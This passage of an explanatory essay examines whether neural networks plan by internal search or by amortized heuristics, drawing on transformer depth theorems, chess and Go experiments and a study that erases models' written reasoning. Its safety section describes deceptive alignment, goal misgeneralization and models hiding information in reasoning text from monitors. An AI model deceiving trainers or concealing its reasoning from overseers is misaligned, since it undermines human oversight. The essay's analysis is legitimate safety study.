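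The limit applies to all computation during the pass, so it constrains an internal search as much as a store of patterns. When a problem needs a long sequence of steps, training can't provide them by building a search into one pass. The system needs recurrence, written reasoning or an external search.

None of this proves anything about the ordinary 8-by-8 board. It has finitely many positions, so in principle a table could list the right answer for each, and looking one up would take a constant number of steps. Nobody could build that table, but the theorem describes only how the required computation grows with n. It gives no minimum size for a network that plays one fixed board well. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise warn that practical transformers may solve these problems easily when inputs are small.

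Even on large boards, EXPTIME-completeness describes only the worst case. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of difficulty for fixed-depth computations: they may fail on at least some inputs, on a fixed share of inputs, or on so many that they do no better than guessing. The chess result establishes only the mildest degree. A network could misjudge a few contrived positions on every large board and still be right about nearly all the positions that players reach.

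For the most severe degree, He et al. asked models to combine a list of rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that results from carrying them out in order. There are 60 possible answers, so guessing is right about 1.7% of the time. Under a standard conjecture, computations of fixed depth do essentially no better than guessing on long lists. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each step solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased this text before the answer, accuracy fell to the guessing rate, including in models trained by reinforcement learning. Models trained without written steps did well on short lists but failed on longer ones, and adding layers increased the length at which they failed.

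No teacher could distil this task into a single pass that works at every length. It is harder to say whether chess or mathematics contains much work of this kind. Erasing the written reasoning of open models with up to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. But these models had learned to rely on their text, and nobody knows the best accuracy a single pass could reach on such problems. The 2025 model could immediately solve competition problems that take people a few minutes, which suggests that the best single-pass accuracy is higher than the erasure experiments imply.

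### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

The answer matters for safety because an inner optimizer could stay competent in unfamiliar situations while pursuing a goal nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek either doors or red things, since both goals produce the same behavior in training. If it learned to seek red things and can plan, it will reach them efficiently in new mazes where the doors are blue and other objects are red. The paper's most serious case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a capable optimizer with the wrong goal behaves during training as if it had the right one.

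A purely amortized policy should instead become less competent as situations become less like its training data. Millidge therefore thought amortized systems were likely to be much safer. Their behaviour should stay close to the training data, and sudden jumps in ability from little data should be rarer. Developers could also shape the system through its data as well as its reward.

The game experiments support this only in part. The chess transformer played worse in Chess960 and Horde, but it solved puzzles with extra queens almost as well as ordinary ones, so a policy's competence can extend somewhat beyond its training. KataGo remained vulnerable to the ring attack even when it searched ten million positions per move, which shows that an optimizer with a faulty evaluator can also be incompetent.

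A policy can also do harm without searching. Distillation copies whatever objective the teacher had. If a programmer accidentally reversed the evaluator in the stone game, the search would choose losing moves, and a policy trained on those moves would learn to lose too, with no separate evaluator to inspect. Likewise, the agent in the maze could reach red objects with only a habit of approaching them and some general navigation skill. Millidge's case for safety depends on the training data giving little probability to dangerous behaviour. One critic replied that this only moves the problem to the quality of the data. Another asked why performance on familiar data should predict behaviour on unfamiliar data, when nobody can list all the ways data can be unfamiliar.

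Many systems will also fall between the two types. Vendrov accepts that search is a matter of degree. A network might make a good first guess and then improve it in five steps, with most of the answer's quality coming from the guess. The Sokoban network searches for box routes, but that doesn't enable it to plan anything else. How dangerous such a system is depends on how much of its competence comes from comparing outcomes at run time, and on how many kinds of outcome it can compare.

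An inner search might even be easier to correct than a bundle of heuristics. If its goal were a separate input, as Wentworth expects, researchers could try to find that input and replace the goal with a better one. A bundle of heuristics has no separate goal to replace. Vendrov speculates that heuristics may instead be easier to predict than a short program with an explicit search. Very simple programs can behave in bafflingly complex ways, such as one that repeatedly applies the rule of halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Neither suggestion has much evidence so far.

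People can put a search around a network whether or not it searches internally. An eight-node search around T82 recovered more than half of the forgotten first moves. The policy became the part of an optimizer that proposes candidates. Vendrov's argument about fixed budgets doesn't apply, because the outer program can run the network as often as its operator will pay for. Commenters on Millidge's post raised the same concern about programs such as AutoGPT, which call a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal.

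Written reasoning creates a similar loop without a separate search program. Millidge distinguished optimizers inside a single pass from those that form across many passes, through the text a model writes and then reads, and noted that a model might hide information in that text. The theorems of He et al. imply that, on tasks that need long sequences of steps, all of the sequential work happens in the text. People who monitor a model can therefore look for that work there, but the theorems hold even if the text is unreadable to people or misstates the model's reasons.
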